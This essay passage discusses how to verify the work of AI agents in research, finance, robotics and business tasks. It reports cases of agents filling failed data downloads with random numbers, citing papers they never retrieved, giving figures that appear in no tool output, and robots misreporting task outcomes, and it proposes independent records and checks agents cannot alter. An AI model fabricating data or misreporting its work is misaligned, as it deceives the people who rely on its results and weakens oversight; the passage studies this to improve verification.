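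Research falls in between, because a verifier can check only some parts of it. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes agents that assist with earth science. When a download failed, some agents replaced the missing climate-model output with random numbers. In one literature review, 7 of the 21 papers that an agent cited had never appeared in its search results. Software now blocks the random numbers and compares every citation with the sources the agent retrieved. Neither check can show that the conclusions follow from the data.

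A correct answer doesn't show that the agent did the work. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), agents answer questions about scanned financial records. In four of the tasks that the model Grok solved, its figures appeared in no tool output, but the grader marked them correct because it checks only the final number. When nobody knows the answer in advance, the verifier has to trace each figure to its source.

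### Robots and plant controllers

Physical laws apply directly to an agent that runs a pump or moves objects. If a robot has put a full kettle on a shelf, as it claims, a scale under the shelf would register the added weight. Physical checks can also help with parts of some office tasks. If an agent changes the number of returned kettles in a stock database, a worker can check that number by counting the kettles in the warehouse.

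Robots can still report results falsely or fail to report them. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as simulated household robots that saw only camera images and had to report the result of each task. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each reached the right physical state in about 40% of episodes. Doubao both reached that state and reported it correctly in 37% of all episodes, but InternVL did so in only 17%. The researchers could score this exactly because the simulator stores the true state of every object. A real house has no such record, so a verifier there would need sensors that the robot can't alter.

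### Which tasks the evidence favours

The industrial approach probably carries over best to payments, orders and bookings, because an outside party with its own interests keeps a record. It also suits code that a verifier can rerun with tests the agent can't edit. It is weaker for changes that exist only on a system the agent administers, unless the company adds an independent copy of the data or an independent way to read it. It can confirm the sources and calculations in research, but for advice it can do little more than rule out particular kinds of misconduct.

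Nobody seems to have measured how much real work falls into each group. Researchers could take several hundred tasks from different occupations and do each one twice on test copies of the systems involved, once successfully and once not. In the failed version, they would change every record that an agent doing the job could alter, so that it matched the successful version. They would then look for records that still differed, and note how long each took to appear and what it cost to obtain. They could weight each task by the harm an undetected failure would cause, so that a large number of trivial tasks didn't decide the result.

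If most of the weighted tasks left such a record, that would support Roger and colleagues' optimism, and companies could focus on giving verifiers access to those records. If few did, the reviewer would be right about most important work, and companies would have to rely more on reading the agent's internal state or limiting what it can do.
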